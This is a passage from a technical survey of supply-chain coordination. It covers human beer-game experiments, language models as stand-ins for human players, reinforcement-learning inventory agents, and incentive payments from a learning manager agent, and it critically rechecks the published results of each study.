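The swings may come from distrust as well as from misjudging the supply line, since a player can understand the game perfectly and still not trust the other three. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), Croson, Donohue, Katok and Sterman call this coordination risk, meaning that each firm's result depends on partners whose ordering rules it cannot know. A wholesaler who fears that the distributor will run out may order extra. The resulting surge in orders makes a shortage more likely.

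To isolate this risk, the four researchers kept customer demand constant and told every player so. Players therefore had no reason to hold stock against changes in demand, but their orders still swung, and the swings grew up the supply chain. The swings shrank when the researchers reduced uncertainty about partners' behaviour, and also when firms held extra stock, which protected them from one another's mistakes without making anyone more predictable. Neither remedy eliminated the bullwhip effect.

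Extra stock can therefore be a sensible response to unreliable partners. An agent that holds more than the theoretical optimum may be planning badly, or it may be correctly allowing for its partners' mistakes. To tell these apart, a researcher can pair the agent with partners that follow a fixed, reliable rule, tell the agent that they do, and see whether it still holds the extra stock.

### Students as a stand-in for managers

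Most participants in these experiments were students playing for small stakes. Many were probably new to the game, and Sterman's sessions took only about 90 minutes, including the explanation. Managers have more practice, so they might avoid the students' mistakes.

Croson and Donohue ran an informal check with 20 members of a professional association of logistics managers. They dropped one of the five teams because its distributor and factory had colluded, though that team still had the worst result. Of the remaining 16 managers, 15 gave their supply line less weight than their stock, as the students had.

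The managers' orders were steadier, however. Their order variance grew by a factor of 2.3 from retailer to factory, compared with 5.4 among the students. The managers' variance rose at 9 of the 12 links, which could plausibly be due to chance. The managers were unpaid volunteers, and many already knew the game, so their steadier orders may reflect experience with the game rather than at work. Sterman's sample also included executives, but he reports their results together with the students'.

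This is reasonable evidence that managers share the students' blind spot, but weak evidence that their costs would be similar. Long and colleagues' comparison of AI agents with student teams relies on the costs being similar.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to ask whether language models could replace the human players. A good substitute would have to make the same mistakes as people, about as often and for similar reasons, so this is a different test from whether a model orders well.

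Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave eleven models the tasks from nine published experiments in operations management. The human data came from the same replication project as Katok and Hyndman's report. The models included GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen. All are now old, and none was a dedicated reasoning model.

The models often reproduced the direction of a human effect. The largest Qwen model did so in seven of the nine experiments, and the smallest did in three. In one experiment, people ordered too little of a high-margin product and too much of a low-margin one, and nine of the eleven models made both mistakes.

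Zhang and colleagues also compared the spread of answers, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move the models' answers, on average, to turn their distribution into the human one. By this measure, all the models differed substantially from people. In the margin experiment, people's orders covered a wide range, while even the strong models kept choosing the same few numbers. For the largest Llama model, the difference in spread accounted for over 70% of the distance in four experiments, including the beer game.

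In the main results, only two of the eleven models reproduced the effect of sharing inventory information in the beer game. A third also passes on the figures in the appendix. The low pass rate does not clearly show that the models fail to imitate people, because Zhang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01, and the students in Minnesota, Dallas and Madison would all have failed that test too. One of the models that passed, GPT-4o mini, had a p-value of about one in ten billion. It responded to the shared information far more consistently than people do, which does not make it a better substitute for them.

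Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran 32 beer games of 20 weeks for each set-up, using the same demand distribution as Croson and Donohue. Every model they tried produced the bullwhip effect when it filled all four roles. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models behave like people but much more steadily. The next table compares the models' order variances with those of the three groups of students.

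| Players | Mean, no sharing | Median, no sharing | Mean, sharing | Median, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Minnesota | 33 | 17 | 22 | 13 |
| Students, Dallas | 8,434 | 20 | 4,347 | 18 |
| Students, Madison | 1,148 | 31 | 4,647 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 19 | 20 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 12 | 18 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58 | 23 | 40 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | 31 | 14 | 14 | 12 |

The claim of much lower variance depends on the means from Dallas and Madison, which a few extreme players dominate. The medians are much closer, and the Minnesota students fall within the models' range on both measures. So in this respect the typical model is fairly similar to the typical student, but the model teams lack the rare player whose orders run completely out of control. Such players may have panicked, mistyped a number or stopped caring. Someone using models to predict how badly a real team could fail would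 need to know which of these caused the extreme orders.

Median variance fell for all four models when they shared inventory information, but Jiang and colleagues also changed the prompt. It asked the models to make globally optimal decisions when they shared information, and to decide only from their local state when they did not. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing everyone's stock from the effect of being told to think about the whole chain.

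### Why a matching average is not enough

Even if the models' averages matched those of human players perfectly, that would not show why the models behave as they do. Amplification can come from sensible forecasting, neglect of the supply line or distrust of partners. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but a bullwhip ratio cannot show which one is responsible.

Another experiment that Zhang and colleagues simulated shows how a model can match people for the wrong reason. Customers decide whether to buy a product after seeing how long they would have to wait for it. If some customers may know whether the product is good, a short wait is a bad sign, like an empty restaurant, and a long wait is a good one. When informed customers might be present, GPT-4's rate of buying after a one-week wait fell from 100% to 12%, as the theory predicts. But when the wait was longer, GPT-4 rarely bought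 whether or not informed customers might be present. It treated the wait as a drawback and not as a sign of quality. A researcher who had tested only short waits would have concluded that the model reasons about queues as people do.

The spread of answers can mislead in the same way. Zhang and colleagues brought a mid-sized Qwen model's answers 12% to 76% closer to the human distribution by adjusting how the model samples its words, usually by making the choice more random. But this variation comes from repeated random draws from one model, whereas the variation in a human experiment comes largely from differences in people's habits. The best settings also changed from one experiment to the next, so a researcher would need human data to find them, which removes much of the reason for using a model in place of people.

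Examining the decisions more closely helps, but it doesn't settle the question either. Jiang and colleagues ran a regression like Croson and Donohue's and found that their models, like human players, gave the supply line less weight than stock in every set-up, with or without shared information. They read this as a human-like bias. But they ran the same test on agents trained by reinforcement learning, with simulated profit as the reward and no human text to imitate, and those agents also underweighted the supply line.

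## Reinforcement learning agents trained in simulated chains

Agents trained by reinforcement learning, like those in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, start by ordering at random and improve only through the rewards they receive. Because they have no prompt to misinterpret, they provide a fairly clean test of whether rewards alone can teach separate firms to coordinate. But the clearest successes so far come from simulations in which only one firm learns or a single controller places every order.

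### How an agent learns to order

The beer-game player that Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues presented in 2017 goes through the same four steps every week during training:

- It reads its own part of the board, including the shipment that has just arrived. It also keeps the numbers from recent weeks, because a single week doesn't show whether orders are rising or the supplier is running late.
- It decides how much more or less to order than its own customer has just ordered. In the simplest version the difference is at most 2 units, so after an incoming order of 4 it can order anything from 2 to 6.
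- It pays that week's cost for stock and backlog.
- It corrects its estimate of what such an order costs in the long run.

Choosing how many weeks of observations an agent remembers is a compromise. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent that cannot see the whole state has to act on its history of observations, which gets longer with every step. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues kept 5 or 10 weeks. An order can take about 16 weeks to arrive if every firm further up the chain is out of stock, so some consequences still fall outside the agent's memory.

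The fourth step uses a method called Q-learning. For each situation and each possible order, the agent has an estimate of the total cost from that week to the end of the game. Leaving out discounting, it updates the estimate like this:

new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × (this week's cost + lowest estimate for next week's situation).

The learning rate η is a small number. Suppose the agent's estimate of the total cost was 40, the week cost 6, and the estimate for the best order in the new situation is 44. The new total is 6 + 44 = 50, so with η = 0.1 the agent's estimate rises from 40 to 41.

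This also deals with the delay between an order and its effects. A shortage in week 9 first raises the estimates for week 8, then in later games those for week 7, and eventually those for week 5, when the agent ordered too little. There are far too many situations to list in a table, so a neural network calculates the estimates, and the method is called a deep Q-network.

Many later studies use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the ordering policy directly. One network, the actor, chooses the order, and another, the critic, predicts future rewards. If the result beats the prediction, training makes the actor's choice more likely, and PPO limits how much the policy can change in one update. *Leveraging Graph Neural Networks and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control* (Kotecha and del Rio Chanona, 2024) uses PPO for agents that choose the settings of a standard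 ordering rule instead of a quantity. Managers already know such rules, so they can check what the agent is doing.

### When every firm learns

Independent learning is the simplest way to train four firms at once. Each firm has its own actor and critic, observes only its own part of the board, and treats the other three firms as part of the environment.

But this environment keeps changing as the other firms learn. Early in training, the wholesaler often runs out, so the retailer learns that goods take eight weeks to arrive and builds up a large stock. Then the wholesaler learns to keep more stock, goods arrive in four weeks, and the retailer has far more beer than it needs. The retailer cuts its orders, which changes the demand that the wholesaler had just learned to serve. In Markov game terms, the probability of the retailer's next state depends on the other firms' policies as well as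 its own order, and those policies change with every update. The usual proofs that learning converges assume these probabilities are fixed, so they don't apply here.

A common remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the critic receives the stock, backlog and orders of every firm, while the actors receive only local information. The critic's estimates can therefore separate the effect of the retailer's order on the retailer's costs from the effect of a shortage at the wholesaler. After training, the researchers discard the critic and each actor places orders independently. Long and colleagues apply the same scheme to a language model that fills all four roles.

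The scheme has drawbacks. Kotecha and del Rio Chanona point out that a critic given full information about every firm can overfit, meaning that the agents learn habits that work only on their training data. Shared rewards also make it hard to assign credit. If the retailer orders well in the same week that the factory orders badly, the chain's cost rises and training discourages both choices. Someone also has to collect every firm's data for training, which is easy inside one company but much harder among four that bargain with each other over prices.

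### One learner among three fixed partners

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues sidestepped the shifting environment by letting only one firm learn while the other three followed fixed rules. They still had to stop the learner from saving money at its partners' expense. After each training game, they added a share of the other firms' costs to the cost that the learner had recorded for every week:

adjusted cost = own cost that week + (β/3) × (chain's average weekly cost − learner's average weekly cost).

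The difference in the last bracket is what the other three firms together paid in an average week. If they paid 9 and β is 20, 60 is added to the learner's cost for every week of that game. Because the addition is the same each week, it doesn't show which of the learner's orders raised the others' costs. The learner can only pick up, over thousands of games, which ordering patterns go with high costs for the others. The researchers had to find β by trial and error. When it was too small, the learner focused on its own costs, and when it was very large, the learner neglected them.

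The learner first played with order-up-to partners. In a simple game where customers buy 0, 1 or 2 units a week, the chain cost 2.3% more on average than one in which all four firms follow a near-optimal order-up-to policy. In three larger games based on earlier experiments, the gaps were 12.6%, 5.8% and 41.5%. The 41.5% figure exaggerates the gap because it comes from Sterman's game, where demand jumps from 4 to 8 and the benchmark's cost was close to zero. The learner wasn't given the demand distribution, but it practised on up to 60,000 games drawn from it, far more data than a real firm would have.

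The more interesting test paired the learner with firms that follow Sterman's formula for how people order. The table shows the chain's average weekly cost in the simple game, depending on which firm the learner runs. When all four firms follow the formula, the cost is 45.1.

| Firm in question | Cost if it learns | Cost if it uses an order-up-to policy |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 35.1 | 36.5 |
| Wholesaler | 25.7 | 33.3 |
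| Distributor | 18.3 | 33.0 |
| Factory | 6.6 | 31.5 |

The learning factory's success probably depends on the rules of this version, in which only the retailer pays for shortages and each unit in stock costs 2 a week. When the factory followed an order-up-to policy, the distributor paid about 10 a week, so it was holding about 5 units. When the factory was a learning agent, the distributor paid 0.24 a week and held almost nothing. The agent seems to have learned to leave its partners' excessive orders unfilled, since it faced no penalty for doing so.

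In the three larger games, replacing an order-up-to player with the learner cut the chain's cost by 24%, 21% and 60% on average. The saving was only 10% to 21% when the learner played the factory, and in two of the three games this was the smallest saving from any position. Results from the simple game alone might have led a researcher to advise companies to automate the factory first.

The learner also had some advantage in this comparison. Its partners did not order sensibly, and it had thousands of games to adjust to them, while the order-up-to player kept a target suited to sensible partners. An order-up-to player with a target tuned to the same partners might have narrowed the gap.

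Finding good settings and training the players for the simple game took almost eleven months of processor time. Reusing parts of a trained network for a new role or new costs cut the time to about 19 days, with gaps of 6% to 13% from the order-up-to benchmark.

These results show that one learner can adapt to partners with bad habits, but not that several learners can adapt to one another.

### Many products and several warehouses

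Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Versatile Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Inventory Management*, tested that on a much larger scale. Their simulator, MABIM, uses real demand data for more than 2,000 products from a retail company and has up to three warehouses in a line. Every product in every warehouse has its own agent, which earns

profit = sales revenue − purchase cost − overflow cost − order charge − holding cost − penalty for unmet demand.

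The agents compete as well as cooperate. Products in the same warehouse share its space, and goods that don't fit incur the overflow cost. Agents for the same product in different warehouses depend on each other for supply.

Yang and colleagues compared two learning methods with two classical rules. IPPO is PPO with independent learners, and QTRAN trains the agents with a central estimate of the value of their combined actions. The classical rules were the order-up-to policy and the (s, S) policy, which orders enough to bring stock back to *S* once it falls to *s*. The table shows mean profit in thousands.

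| Method | 1 warehouse, 200 products | 1 warehouse, 2,000 products | 1 warehouse, 200 products, a quarter of the space | 3 warehouses, 200 products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to, fixed target | 6.29 | 4.48 | −7.4 | 8.45 |
| (s, S), tuned on earlier data | 8.18 | 6.69 | 3.32 | 7.92 |
| (s, S), tuned on the test data | 8.81 | 7.97 | 4.55 | 8.27 |
| IPPO | 9.83 | 1.96 | −1.9 | 4.25 |
| QTRAN | 9.07 | 8.32 | 2.04 | 8.09 |
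| IPPO upstream, order-up-to elsewhere | – | – | – | 10.14 |
| QTRAN upstream, order-up-to elsewhere | – | – | – | 9.18 |

In the first column, IPPO beats the order-up-to policy by 56%, but the order-up-to target is calculated without the fixed charge for each order or the limited space. IPPO's lead is 20% over an (s, S) policy tuned on earlier data, and 12% over one tuned on the test data itself, which no real firm could do. IPPO did well here in every comparison, but the size of its lead depends mostly on which policy it is compared with.

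With three warehouses, IPPO earned only half as much as the order-up-to policy. When Yang and colleagues used IPPO only in the upstream warehouse and the order-up-to policy in the others, profit more than doubled and was higher than with any other method. They attribute IPPO's poor result when it ran all three warehouses to a lack of information passing between them. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the order-up-to warehouses shared no information either. The number of learners isn't a convincing explanation. Three warehouses with 200 products make 600 agents, and in a single warehouse IPPO beat both classical rules with 500 agents and still beat the ordinarily tuned (s, S) policy with 1,000. The difficulty of learning while other warehouses keep changing their policies fits the results better, though nobody has tested this directly in MABIM.

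All the agents here belonged, in effect, to one retailer. Separate companies add another difficulty, because each may gain at the other's expense.

### A factory and a retailer with separate profits

*Collaborating in a competitive world* reduces the chain to a factory and a retailer, each with its own policy. Both choose how much to order and what price between 0 and 6 to charge, and goods arrive without delay. In each of 30 periods they receive

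retailer's reward = *p*ᵣ*D* − *p*_f*Q*ᵣ − 0.2*I*ᵣ − 140 × retailer's shortage − retailer's overflow

factory's reward = *p*_f*Q*ᵣ − 0.2*Q*_f − 0.2*I*_f − 70 × factory's shortage − factory's overflow.

Here *D* is customer demand, *p* is a firm's price, *Q* its order and *I* its stock. Overflow is stock beyond 20 units at the retailer and 60 at the factory. The study's term for this is "backlog", which usually means something else. Each customer the retailer cannot serve costs it 140, at least 23 times what a served customer pays.

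With soft actor-critic (SAC), a learning method that encourages the agent to vary its choices, the factory earned 1,497 and the retailer 394 when demand averaged 10 units. When demand averaged 2, the retailer earned 131 and the factory 93, and the factory's average price fell from 5.54 to 3.08. The retailer's limited space may explain the difference. A full store lasts more than a week at low demand but two days at high demand, when the retailer has to keep buying at almost any price.

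The sizes of these profits are less trustworthy than their ranking. The retailer's payments to the factory cancel out of the two firms' combined profit, so only customers bring money in. At high demand, customers can pay at most 10 × 6 × 30 = 1,800 on average, yet the reported combined profit is 1,891 after costs. In the same study, a single policy trained to run both firms reportedly earned 2,385 at low demand, where customers can pay at most 360. Either the games ran longer than 30 periods or the program calculated rewards differently from the published formulas. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the comparison of 2,385 with the 224 that two separate policies earned should not count as evidence of a tenfold gain from central control.

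The study also tested a way to encourage cooperation without profit sharing. Each agent paid a penalty for its partner's shortages as well as its own, so the factory lost 140 for every customer the retailer could not serve, and the retailer lost 70 for every unit the factory could not deliver. At high demand, rewards fell slightly, to 1,446 for the factory and 376 for the retailer. At low demand, they fell to 30 for the factory and 127 for the retailer. These figures include the new penalties, so the falls do not prove that the firms ordered worse. But stock levels and prices barely changed, so the penalty achieved little. This is not very surprising, because neither firm has much control over its partner's shortages. The factory can't place the retailer's orders, and the retailer can relieve the factory only by ordering less.

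Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026) suspected in *Sharing is caring* that the agents knew too little about each other. In a new version of the simulation, the factory could tell the retailer how much stock it held. Depending on the experiment, it told the truth, reported a random number, said nothing, or chose among the three each time. The penalties for a partner's shortages were milder, at 20 per unit for the factory and 10 for the retailer. The table shows the two firms' combined profit, excluding these penalties and averaged over ten repetitions.

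| What the factory reported | High demand, no partner penalty | High demand, partner penalty | Low demand, no partner penalty | Low demand, partner penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,323 | 1,262 | −52 | 8 |
| The truth | 1,317 | 1,195 | −119 | 22 |
| A random number | 1,335 | 1,312 | −145 | −145 |
| Its own choice each time | 1,311 | 1,288 | −128 | −55 |

Lying, which here meant giving random numbers unrelated to the factory's stock, gave the best results at high demand. Without the partner penalty, it raised profit by less than 1% compared with silence, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

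Wang and colleagues report that, at low demand, truthful sharing together with the penalty improved total profit by 142% and helped both firms. The total rose by 74, from −52 to 22, but the penalty alone accounts for 60 of that. Adding truthful sharing then raised the factory's profit from 5 to 110 and turned the retailer's profit of 3 into a loss of 88. So truthful sharing mostly moved money from the retailer to the factory.

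Without the penalty, truthful reports made the results worse. The retailer kept an average of 5.5 units in stock instead of 9 and ran out about three times as often. If the factory's policy had been fixed, a retailer that learned perfectly could have ignored the reports and done no worse than before. The loss must therefore come from imperfect learning or from how the factory adapted to a better-informed retailer.

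The designers' pricing also determined who profited in this version. They fixed the retailer's buying and selling prices for beer at 6, leaving it no margin to cover its other costs. Its losses of between 361 and 440 at high demand are therefore not evidence of weak bargaining or bad ordering.

### How the rules and the opponents decide the ranking

The studies so far used different simulators, costs and opponents, which makes it hard to tell which method orders best. Barati and Hu (2026), in *gym-invmgmt*, ran about 30 methods under one set of rules. Their 22 core scenarios vary four things:

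- The network is either a single line or a branching one, with three factories, two distributors and one retailer.
- Demand is stable, follows real Walmart sales, or has a trend and seasons, with or without a sudden shock.
- Unserved customers either wait or leave.
- In eight scenarios, customers remember shortages. Each period with a shortage multiplies average demand by 0.90, and each period without one multiplies it by 1.01, so it takes eleven good periods to make up for one bad one.

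Every method was tested on the same ten demand paths in each scenario. Barati and Hu express profit as a percentage of what a planner who knew all future demand could earn. In the table, "informed" methods are given the current demand pattern, such as its average and trend, but not what customers will buy. The others must estimate demand from past sales.

| Method | Informed? | Stable demand | Changing demand | Customers remember shortages | All 22 |
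|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic programming | Yes | 97 | 99 | 89 | 95 |
| Stochastic programming | No | 92 | 61 | 58 | 66 |
| PPO with a transformer network | Yes | 74 | 77 | 71 | 75 |
| Learned correction to an order-up-to rule | Yes | 87 | 68 | 73 | 73 |
| Echelon order-up-to rule | Yes | 88 | 67 | 71 | 72 |
| Echelon order-up-to rule | No | 84 | 50 | 55 | 58 |
| Imitation of an expert policy | No | 95 | 33 | 59 | 53 |
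| SAC | Yes | −13 | 35 | 73 | 40 |

Stochastic programming was the strongest method that did not know future demand. In each period, it generates several possible sequences of future demand, looks for the plan with the best average result across them, and places only the first order in that plan. Preparing for several futures matters a great deal, as a similar planner that considers only the average future earned 58% even when informed.

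The best learned policy, PPO with a transformer, was well behind at 75%, but it was much faster, taking about 0.2 seconds for a 30-period game compared with nearly 8 seconds for informed stochastic programming. That difference would hardly matter to a firm that orders a few products once a week, but it might matter to one that reorders hundreds of thousands of products every day.

The same table could support opposite conclusions about whether learning beats classical optimisation, depending on how much information the benchmark has. The transformer beats uninformed stochastic programming by 9 points but loses by 20 when both have the same information. Its 17-point lead over the uninformed order-up-to rule shrinks to about 3 points when the rule has the same information. The learned correction scores 73%, within a point of the informed order-up-to rule, and an uninformed version of it scored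 58%, the same as the uninformed rule. A win over a benchmark policy that has less information may therefore measure only the value of the information.

But more information does not always help a learner. SAC scored 60% without the demand information and 40% with it. Barati and Hu trace this to a bad training run on the single-line network. They trained many of the learned policies only once per network, so such a result may reflect one unlucky run more than a weakness of the method.

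The choice of scenarios matters just as much. With stable demand, the transformer performs worse than every simple ordering rule in the study, including the uninformed ones, but it outperforms them all when demand changes. The imitation policy is nearly perfect with stable demand but earns only a third of the possible profit when demand changes, because its expert never demonstrated some of the situations that arise. SAC loses money with stable demand, yet it slightly outperforms the transformer when customers remember shortages. The shape of the supply network also changes the ranking. A policy built on a graph neural network, which processes the map of who supplies whom, does well on the branching network but is less reliable on the single line.

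Barati and Hu's comparison also puts the learners at some disadvantage. They used one trained policy for all the scenarios on a network, while they recalculated the stochastic programming plan for each situation. Policies trained for a single scenario might have scored higher there, but would have needed retraining whenever conditions changed.

In all these results, one controller placed the orders for the whole network. Barati and Hu chose this deliberately and do not claim that real supply chains work this way. If separate agents had run the firms, a low score could have meant that they managed stock badly or that they got in each other's way, and the score alone could not have shown which. With a single controller, the benchmark measures skill at managing inventory, not coordination. To measure coordination, a researcher could train the same method twice on the same scenarios, once as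 a single controller and once as separate agents with only local information. The drop in profit would show how much is lost by dividing the decisions. Giving the separate agents a shared reward would then show how much of that loss comes from conflicting interests.

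## A manager that pays the agents, and three ways to measure its effect

A buyback contract can recover the profit that one supplier and one retailer lose through selfish ordering, if someone who knows the costs works out the right prices beforehand. In a larger chain, there may be nobody who knows the right prices. Akatsuka and colleagues therefore added a manager, another learning agent that works out by trial and error what to pay the others. In their chain of three factories and two suppliers, they report that the raw reward rose by 22.2%, the agents' reward by 23.8% and the manager's reward by 20.1%. All three figures are measures of the same improvement, and their sizes depend heavily on how the researchers defined the reward.

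### The factories' dilemma in numbers

A simulated year has 52 weeks. On day 1 of each week, the factories order parts. On day 2, their retailers order between 50 and 150 finished items from each factory. Items that leave after day 3 are late. The cheap supplier charges 2 per part and makes 100 parts a day, while the expensive one charges 5 and makes 450 a day. The three factories together need about 300 parts in an average week. The cheap supplier takes three days to make that many, so the factories can't ship every item on time unless they already have some in stock.

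Each factory's raw reward for the week has two halves:

raw reward = 0.5 × (profit − 400) / 300 + 0.5 × bonus.

Profit is 10 for every item shipped, minus the cost of parts and minus 1 for every item in stock. The bonus is 1 for all three factories if the chain as a whole ships at least 80% of the week's orders on time, and 0 otherwise.

These numbers show how strong the temptation to buy cheap parts is. An expensive part costs 3 more than a cheap one, which lowers a factory's reward by 0.5 × 3/300 = 0.005, while the bonus raises it by 0.5. A factory can order at most 99 parts a week from each supplier. Suppose the chain would earn the bonus if one factory bought 99 expensive parts instead of 99 cheap ones. That factory would lose 0.495 and gain 0.5, a net gain of only 0.005, while the other two would each gain 0.5 without spending more. If the three shared the expensive purchase equally,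 each would lose 0.165 and gain 0.5. Each would be much better off than without the bonus, but would do better still by leaving the expensive parts to the other two.

### How the manager pays

The manager sees everything the three factories see, plus their latest orders. Each week it sets two rates for each factory, one per supplier, and pays the factory in the following week:

payment = rate for cheap parts × cheap parts ordered + rate for expensive parts × expensive parts ordered.

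The factories also see their rates before they order, so a rate can act as a signal as well as a price. If *r*ᵢ is factory *i*'s raw reward and *p*ᵢ its payment, the agents learn to maximise these totals:

factory *i*: Σₜ γᵗ (*r*ᵢ + *p*ᵢ)

manager: Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ (*r*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ).

All four agents learn by deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). Like PPO, this method uses an actor and a critic, but the actor outputs a single order instead of a probability for each possible order. Training shifts that order toward what the critic predicts will earn more. Akatsuka and colleagues trained the factories for 500 simulated years, with and without the manager, and repeated both setups with 10 random seeds. They scored the last 25 years of every run.

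Without the manager, the factories bought mostly from the cheap supplier. With it, they bought more from the expensive one, their profit fell, and they delivered on time more often. The manager paid at random when training began, then quickly cut its payments.

### One improvement reported three times

The table gives the average weekly reward per factory.

| Reward | Without manager | With manager | Reported gain |
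|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.505 | 0.617 | 22.2% |
| Agent (raw plus payment) | 0.505 | 0.625 | 23.8% |
| Manager (raw minus payment) | 0.505 | 0.610 | 20.1% |

The agent reward is 0.008 above the raw reward, and the manager reward is 0.007 below it. Apart from rounding, both differences equal the average payment, so the raw reward and the payment determine the other two rewards. The experiment's one main finding is therefore that the raw reward rose by 0.112 while the manager paid out about 0.008.

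The published figures also contain two slips. A rise from 0.505 to 0.610 is 20.8%, not the reported 20.1%. The spread of the manager's reward is 0.079 in the results table but 0.051 in the text. The table is probably right, because the spread of the raw reward is also 0.079, and subtracting such a small payment could hardly narrow it.

The payment is puzzlingly small. An expensive part costs 0.005 more than a cheap one, so 0.008 covers the difference for fewer than two parts a week. A factory that bought 40 expensive parts instead of cheap ones would give up 0.2 to receive 0.008. Yet the factories' behaviour must have changed a lot. The bonus makes up half the reward and profit fell, so the share of weeks in which the chain earned the bonus must have risen by more than 22 percentage points.

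So the payments at the end of training were probably far too small to explain the factories' orders. The larger payments early in training may have got the factories to buy expensive parts, and the bonus may then have given them enough reason to continue. Or the rates may have worked as a signal that helped the factories settle which of them would buy the expensive parts that week. Akatsuka and colleagues did not test a manager that sends signals but pays nothing, so their results cannot show whether the payments were necessary.

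### What the raw reward measures

The "raw" reward combines profit and punctuality, although its name suggests something more basic, such as money. Akatsuka and colleagues conclude that their method "increases the total profit of all the players", but in their results profit fell and only the combined score rose.

Whether the change counts as an improvement depends on the weights given to profit and the bonus. With equal weights, one week on target is worth as much to each factory as 300 in profit. Suppose the manager lowered each factory's weekly profit by 60 and raised the share of weeks with a bonus by 42 percentage points. That would produce the reported gain of about 0.11 (−0.10 + 0.21). With a weight of 0.8 on profit and 0.2 on the bonus, the same orders would lower the score by about 0.08. In this example, the manager would lower the score whenever profit had more than about two-thirds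 of the weight, but the real break-even point depends on how far profit fell.

The bonus also has a threshold at 80% of orders on time. A week with 79% on time earns the same as a week with none, and a week with 80% earns the same as one with 100%. A higher score therefore shows that the chain reached the target more often, but not how long customers waited for late items.

Another problem with the percentage gain is that it depends on an offset in the reward. Akatsuka and colleagues subtract 400 from profit to keep the weekly reward roughly between 0 and 1. This changes the starting score from which the percentage is calculated, although it doesn't affect which orders are best, because every year has 52 weeks and every policy loses the same amount.

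| Offset | Raw reward without manager | Raw reward with manager | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.172 | 1.284 | 9.6% |
| 300 | 0.672 | 0.784 | 16.7% |
| 400 (published) | 0.505 | 0.617 | 22.2% |
| 600 | 0.172 | 0.284 | 65% |

Percentage changes in reward depend on an arbitrary zero point, as they do for temperature. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is an increase of 100%, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, is only 36%. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study how a designer can discover what agents want by paying them and watching how they respond. They note that behaviour can reveal only how much better one action is for an agent than another, because adding a constant to all of an agent's rewards leaves its choices unchanged.

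The difference of 0.112 is a better summary than any of the percentages because it doesn't depend on the offset. A factory would need about 67 more in weekly profit, with punctuality unchanged, to gain as much.

### How certain the gain is

The raw reward is 0.505 ± 0.025 without the manager and 0.617 ± 0.079 with it. The results table does not define the ± values, but they may be standard deviations across the 10 runs, like the error bands in the study's learning curves. If so, a 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.05 to 0.17, or 11% to 34% of the reward without the manager. If they are standard errors instead, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.29, and the experiment would not rule out zero effect.

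The first reading seems more likely, so the manager probably raised the score. But the spread was three times as large with the manager as without it. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gained very little, and a company that trained such a manager only once could not count on getting the average result.

### Who pays the manager

The manager treats the factories' raw reward as its own income, but the factories keep that reward too, so the agent and manager rewards add up to 1.235 per factory, twice the reward the environment gave. Counting the reward twice makes sense only if somebody else benefits whenever the factories do. Akatsuka and colleagues accept this condition and say their approach suits cases in which an independent organisation benefits from the agents' profits and can return some of the money to them.

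In principle, that organisation could cover payments of 0.008 if it received 7% of the 0.112 improvement. But it would have to benefit from punctuality, because profit fell. A tax authority that takes a percentage of the factories' profits would collect less than before and have to make the payments as well. A large customer who loses money whenever deliveries are late would be a more natural sponsor.

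The factories could also fund the scheme themselves. A flat fee of 0.008 a week would leave the average factory with the raw reward of 0.617, still well above 0.505. However, the study reports only averages over the three factories. If one factory bought most of the expensive parts and the manager paid it too little, it could end up worse off even though the average rose.

The two-firm chain in *Collaborating in a competitive world* shows how an average can hide this. At high demand, the firms' average profit was 8% higher when they learned by SAC than by PPO, but the retailer's profit was a fifth lower, at 394 instead of 494. The size of these profits is doubtful, but the example shows why an incentive study should report each firm's result separately.

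*Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) examines the funding problem for a retailer and a supplier who plan deliveries together, when each knows its own costs but not the other's. The paper uses the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, a payment rule from auction theory under which each firm does best by reporting its costs honestly. The rule charges each firm for the costs its participation imposes on the other, or pays it for the benefit it brings.

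Suppose the retailer earns 50 and the supplier 30 under their usual arrangement, while the best joint plan would give them 45 and 50 before any payments. The joint plan is worth 15 more in total.

- The supplier pays 5, because the joint plan costs the retailer 5.
- The retailer should receive 20, because the joint plan gains the supplier 20.
- Whoever runs the scheme therefore collects 5 and owes 20, a deficit of 15. This is the whole gain from cooperating.

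If the retailer runs the scheme, it has to cover the deficit. It ends up with 45 + 5 = 50, the same as before, and the supplier keeps the entire gain of 15. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the retailer also charge a fixed fee. A fee of 6 would leave the retailer better off by 6 and the supplier by 9. If the fee were above 15, the supplier would not take part, and the retailer does not know that limit in advance.

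Other payment rules face this difficulty too. Bergemann and colleagues cite a 1983 theorem by Myerson and Satterthwaite, which shows that no scheme can in general achieve the best joint plan, honest reports, willing participants and a balanced budget all at once. Akatsuka and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a sponsor with money to spend and factories that don't try to mislead it.

Another option is to have no sponsor. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies agents whose owners can pay each other's agents to choose certain actions. Each payment comes out of the payer's own earnings, so it can't be counted as free money.

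### Comparisons that would explain the gain

The study compares the manager only with factories that learn independently. The comparison shows that the manager helped, but not how much of the possible improvement it achieved or whether something simpler would have worked as well.

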